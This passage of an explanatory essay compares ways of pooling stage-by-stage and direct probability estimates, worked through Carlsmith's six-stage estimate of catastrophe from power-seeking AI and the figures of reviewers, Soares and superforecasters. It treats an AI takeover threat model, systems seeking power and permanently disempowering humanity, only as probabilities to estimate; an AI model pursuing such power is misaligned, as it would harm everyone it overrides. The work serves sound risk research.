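Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 sets of questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can use these to measure the consistency of longer-term forecasts now, but can't measure their accuracy until the outcomes are known. A closer test of methods for reconciling direct and stage-by-stage estimates would use processes with many necessary steps and frequent outcomes, such as bills passing through a legislature or drugs passing through clinical trials. One group would estimate the probability of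 the final outcome and another the probabilities of the stages. A researcher would then score the direct estimates, the products of the stage estimates, and several ways of pooling the two. If the final outcomes had probabilities near 5%, the researcher would need several hundred cases to tell the better methods apart.

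## How each method changes an estimate of AI catastrophe

Carlsmith's 2021 report contains the kind of chain that those experiments did not test, with six stages that end in an unprecedented event. Each of his estimates assumes that all the earlier stages have occurred:

| Stage, by 2070 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
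| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

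The third and fifth stages, at 40% each, lower the total most. For the third, Carlsmith expects fully safe systems to be very hard to build, but he also expects testing to expose many problems and thinks training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. For the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of disempowering everyone. Still, he thinks a world that had suffered that much damage from AI would be in serious trouble.

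Suppose that someone accepts all six values but gives the whole event 20% when asked directly. The 20% is an invented figure. The methods from the earlier sections then give these answers:

| Method | Result | Weight on product |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the product and give other routes no chance | 5.1% | 100% |
| Weight by precision, with equal errors in probability | 5.9% | 95% |
| Correct both estimates for a pull towards one half, then average in log-odds | 9.8% | 50% |
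| Average in log-odds | 10.4% | 50% |
| Weight by precision, with equal errors in log-odds | 10.8% | 47% |
| Average the probabilities | 12.6% | 50% |
| Weight by precision in log-odds, with stage errors correlated at 0.5 | 14.7% | 24% |
| Attribute the whole gap to other routes | 20% | – |

The highest answer is almost four times the lowest, although every row starts from the same judgments.

### Why the answers differ

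The last row requires the strongest assumption about the world. If other routes explain the whole gap, a catastrophe must have a 15.7% chance in futures where the chain fails. It probably can't happen in the 35% of futures where nobody can build the systems, so the missing 15 percentage points have to come from the 60% where the systems are feasible but a later stage fails. A catastrophe would need a one-in-four chance in those futures. Carlsmith allows only a percentage point or two for such routes, and adding 1.5 points to the product raises the average in log-odds only from 10.4% to 11.8%.

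The two simple averages suit different kinds of doubt. Someone who thinks one of the two estimates is exactly right, but has no idea which, should give 5.1% and 20% equal weight, which yields 12.6%. Averaging in log-odds suits someone who thinks one estimate is too high and the other too low by a similar factor.

The 5.9% is the strangest result, because the direct estimate barely affects it. Suppose every stated number has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A 5-point error in the third stage changes the product by only 0.6 points, because the other five stages multiply to 12.8%. A 5-point error in the first stage changes it by 0.4 points. If the six errors are independent, the product has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The direct estimate's standard deviation is still 5 points, so its variance is 19 times as large and it gets about a twentieth of the weight. Searching for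 the nearest coherent set by squared distance gives nearly the same answer, 6.0%, and moves no stage by more than about two points.

The assumption of equal errors fits badly with Carlsmith's report that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. If the product had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, 10% would be more than four standard deviations away.

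If every judgment has the same size of error in log-odds, the product is about as reliable as the direct estimate, with 1.12 times its variance. The two 40% stages account for 71% of the product's variance, and the 95% stage for almost none. The formula gives 10.8%, and searching all the coherent sets gives 10.1%. The search changes the stages much more than the probability version did, raising both 40% stages to 51% and both 65% stages to 71%.

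The 14.7% figure assumes that the stage errors share a cause. For example, a person who has too much faith in governments might underestimate the third, fourth and fifth stages together. If every pair of stage errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the product rises from 1.12 to 3.13 times that of a single judgment, and the product's weight in the pooled estimate falls by about half. If the error in the direct estimate also has a correlation of 0.5 with each stage error, the product's weight becomes −7% and the pooled estimate is 22%. Restricting the weights to between 0 and 1 would give 20%.

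Correcting for a pull towards one half changes little here. Under the simple formula, stated probabilities cannot on average exceed 1 − d, so the 95% for the last stage suggests that d is at most about 0.05. At that value, the correction raises the probabilities of the likely stages and lowers the two at 40%, and the product rises only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The direct estimate falls from 20% to 16.7%.

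### Working backwards from the direct estimate

Another way to examine the gap is to ask what stage estimates would produce 20%. If the person changes the log-odds of every stage by the same amount, each stage's odds have to rise by a factor of about 2.2:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% |
| Needed for a product of 20% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 98% |

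None of these changes looks extreme, so a person could hold both sets of numbers at different times without noticing that they had changed their mind. The table also splits a dispute about one total into six narrower questions. A person has a reason to lower the 20% if 60% seems too high for the third stage even after they imagine the first two, and a reason to raise the product if all the new values seem reasonable.

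The stages don't all have to shift equally. Changing a single stage can't close the gap, because even making one of the 40% stages certain would raise the total only to 12.8%. Raising both 40% stages to 79% and leaving the others alone would close it. A person who knows which stages they are least sure of can start with those.

The chain also dates from April 2021. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and companies now compete openly to build systems that plan and act. Setting the first two stages to 1 raises the product to 9.9%. This is the upper limit on the effect of changing those two stages, and it doesn't imply that both have occurred. The second stage concerns strong incentives to build systems that meet Carlsmith's whole definition, not just any AI agent. It could still fail if simpler or more specialised systems turn out to do the same work as well.

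New evidence about the first two stages also changes the direct estimate, so comparing the updated product of 9.9% with the old 20% would be a mistake. If a catastrophe requires both stages, learning that both have happened raises the direct estimate to 38% (20% divided by their combined probability of 52%). That is still almost four times the product, so the disagreement about the later stages remains.

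### How Carlsmith came to think 5% was too low

Carlsmith's note of May 2022 raises his total from 5% to more than 10% without giving new stage values. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023) explains how he had come to distrust the 5%. Since he gave the necessary systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070, the 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once they existed. He tried to imagine facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify.

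In effect, Carlsmith compared the product of his last five stages with a direct estimate of the same conditional risk, and favored the direct estimate. For the total to exceed 10% with the first stage at 65%, the risk given such systems has to exceed 15%. If he changed only the fifth stage, he would have to raise it from 40% to 78%. Replying to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising that stage, because a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to full disempowerment than he had assumed.

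*Predictable updating about AI risk* relies on the rule that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold after seeing new evidence. So a person should see at most a 1-in-x chance that their probability will ever be x times as high. For example, someone whose estimate is 5% should see at most a 25% chance that it will ever reach 20%. If they think that is more likely, their current estimate is too low.

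Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with a person who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be frighteningly capable. The person expects to put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But when the model arrives and is frighteningly capable, the person's estimate jumps to 50%. If that reaction was foreseeable, the earlier total should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Critics of long chains describe the same poor conditioning.

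The argument's weakness is that the later reaction may be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen much more by then, but he calls this a judgment call. He gives a reason for preferring a direct estimate, but his revision isn't evidence that direct estimates are more accurate.

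### Soares's chain and the number of stages

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the shorter version of the argument and gave its three stages 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% was the chance that AI would take longer than he expected. He thought 77% was too low because he had made the estimates quickly and suspected he hadn't fully escaped the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, and because he expected some catastrophes that wouldn't meet all three conditions.

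Soares then tested the first suspicion by estimating Carlsmith's six stages, again quickly, at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. A longer chain can be less probable without any inconsistency, since it may add requirements. But Soares treated the incentives as certain, so the third of the six stages is nearly the same question as the second of the three, and he gave it 90% instead of 95%. The last three stages together correspond to the final stage of the shorter version, but they multiply to 90%, and he had given that stage 95%. These two small differences account for the whole drop from 77% to 69%.

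This is one person's rough arithmetic, but it shows the effect that critics of long chains worry about. Pooling wouldn't help him, because he thought both 69% and 77% were too low, and their average is about 73%.

Soares also sketched a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that deals with the problem competently. He suggested that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers. Adding that 22.5% to Carlsmith's 5.1% for catastrophe gives only 28%, when the two outcomes should add up to 100%. The survival chain implies a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Averaging that with Carlsmith's 5.1% in log-odds gives 30%, which is far above every figure in the first table of results.

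Carlsmith replied that the sketch depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive, and that this clearly isn't certain. For example, a moderately competent research community might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If humanity had a one-in-three chance of survival when one or more conditions failed, its overall chance would be 48% instead of 22.5%. Anyone pooling the survival chain with Carlsmith's should therefore first add the chance of surviving when a condition fails.

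### What the reviewers' numbers add

The people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, among them philosophers and AI forecasters, gave their own values for the stages and an overall figure that didn't have to be the product. Nine of them gave a usable number for every stage. All the figures below are percentages:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
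| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
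| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Eight of the nine totals are close to the product of the reviewer's stage probabilities, which suggests that most reviewers got their totals by multiplying. If so, those totals are not separate direct estimates that can be compared with the stage-by-stage estimates.

Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers are the exception. His stages multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and raised the Multiple-Stage Fallacy as a concern. If he meant 65% for the same event, the pooling methods give between 50% and 57%. The weights also reverse from the invented case. With equal errors in probability, the product gets 39% of the weight instead of 95%, because his stage probabilities are high and multiplying them shrinks their errors much less. With equal errors in log-odds, it gets 70% instead of 47%. The choice of method matters less for him mainly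 because his two estimates are only 0.9 apart in log-odds, while 5.1% and 20% are 1.5 apart.

The reviewers' combined estimate also depends on whether we average their probabilities before or after multiplying the stages. Suppose one person gives two stages 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging each stage first gives 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. Multiplying each person's probabilities first gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. Averaging first gives a lower result because it ignores that the person who thinks the first stage is likely also thinks the second is likely.

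Averaging the nine reviewers' estimates for each stage and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own estimates and then averaging the products gives 11.2%. The second figure is the better summary of the group if each reviewer counts equally. An analyst who wants pooled stage estimates can average the reviewers' running products at each stage and divide each average by the one before it. In the two-person example, the running averages are 0.5 and 0.41, so the pooled second stage is 0.82. This gives the first person nine times as much influence on the second stage, which makes sense because that person thinks the first stage is nine times as likely as the second person does.

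The same arithmetic applies to one person who is undecided between two views. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a pessimistic view, in which Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth stages have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%, and an optimistic one, in which they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's values. But if the other three stages keep their probabilities, the whole chain has a probability of 11%, more than twice Carlsmith's 5.1%. Conditioning each stage on the earlier ones would give the three stages probabilities of 40%, 84% and 66%, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the favourable and unfavourable worlds.

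This example doesn't show that Carlsmith made the mistake. He wrote that assuming the second and third stages raised his estimate for the fourth "a lot", so he had conditioned on them to some extent. In his exchange with Soares, he suggested several factors that could link the stages, including a very rapid increase in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. He doubted that the difficulty of the technical problem was closely linked to how soon the systems arrive.

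Reviewers who give a higher probability for one stage do tend to give higher probabilities for the others. After conversion to log-odds, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages are positive. If each correlation were an independent coin toss, two or fewer would be negative about 0.4% of the time. But the correlations aren't independent, since they all come from the same few people's answers. The calculation also leaves out one reviewer and spreads Soares's three numbers across six stages. The person who made it warned readers not to trust it and wondered whether it would have appeared if it hadn't supported the argument.

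One very low estimate can shift an average taken in log-odds much more than an average of the probabilities. Averaging the nine products in log-odds gives 1.3%, but leaving out David Thorstad raises this to 5.2%. The average of the probabilities moves only from 11.2% to 12.6%. Thorstad's total of 0.00002% depends mostly on the 0.1% he gave the third stage and the 0.5% he gave the fifth. According to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he later called even that total too generous and doubted whether it makes sense to estimate the risk at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) has since objected to an idea behind these stages, that agents with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that the leading defences of the idea don't establish it in a form strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. If he is right, several stages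 become less likely together, which supports a low estimate but not one as precise as 0.00002%.

Rohin Shah disagreed more mildly in the Alignment Newsletter. He estimated the probability of each stage without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3% overall. He then decided he had underestimated the fourth stage and raised the total to about 4%, but he considered all these differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

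### The superforecasters' medians

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a larger exercise, in which the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six stages. Their median estimates were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for all six stages occurring was 1%, about five times as high. Such a gap between medians can arise even if each forecaster's own estimates are consistent.

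Medians don't follow the chain rule, because the middle answer for each stage can come from a different person. Multiplying a group's stage medians can therefore give a higher or lower figure than the median of its members' individual products. For the nine reviewers in the table, the product of the medians is 9.6%, but the median of the products is 3.5%. Anyone using a group's published medians should look at the individual forecasts before treating such a gap as a sign of bias.

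The survey also asked the forecasters whether the product of their stage probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Their answers are more useful than a comparison of medians because they can show whether one person's judgments conflict.

Other answers from the same project show that estimates can differ because the questions differ. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which doesn't conflict with the 1% because its deadline is 130 years later. They also gave an 80% chance of the systems in Carlsmith's first stage. Carlsmith notes that this is compatible with 40% for AGI because the definitions differ, but he questions whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap.

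Comparing the estimates stage by stage shows where he and the superforecasters disagree. They were more pessimistic about the first three stages, and using their estimates for those would double his total. But his 40% for the fifth stage is eight times their 5%, and this difference affects the total more than any other. He hasn't moved far towards their view, because few of their written arguments persuaded him and their record is less proven on such long-range questions. He is especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth stage, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

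### Choosing between the product, the direct estimate and a range

That kind of diagnosis is the best reason to rely on the product. A reader who sees only 5% and 1% can't tell whether two forecasters disagree about how soon the technology will arrive or about whether people could regain control of it. A reader who sees the stages can also replace a number they reject and keep the rest, as Shah and the reviewers did. The stages also suit the subject fairly well. Carlsmith told Soares that even the simplest version of the argument needs at least two premises, that AI of this kind arrives and that everyone dies as a result. He said three premises seemed close to the minimum. The product deserves most trust when the forecaster has checked that the stages are necessary and has estimated each one after seriously imagining that the earlier ones have happened.

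A direct estimate can account for links between stages that the person can't easily put into numbers, and it doesn't fall just because someone split a stage in two. Soares's 77% and 69% show why that matters. Carlsmith's revision suggests that it helps to ask about the risk once the technology exists, as he did, and not only about the whole event. That risk is easier to picture and leaves out the question of timing. A direct estimate is harder to defend when the person can't say what it includes, or when it mostly repeats the opinions of friends, a danger Carlsmith saw in his own case.

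If someone can't explain the gap, a range is more honest than any single figure in the first table of results. The range should be wider than 5.1% to 20%, because both of those numbers are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his stages, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. If all six stages had the same probability, it would be 46% per stage for the low total and 86% for the high one. He also drew the stage probabilities at random from ranges, which narrowed the spread but missed some of the correlations between stages.

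Someone who has to price insurance or compare the risk with others must still turn the range into a single number, and weighting 5.1% and 20% equally gives 12.6% again. But many decisions are the same at 5% as at 20%. If a decision changes somewhere between the two, the backward calculation shows what to investigate, starting with the third and fifth stages, where a given change in log-odds moves the total most.
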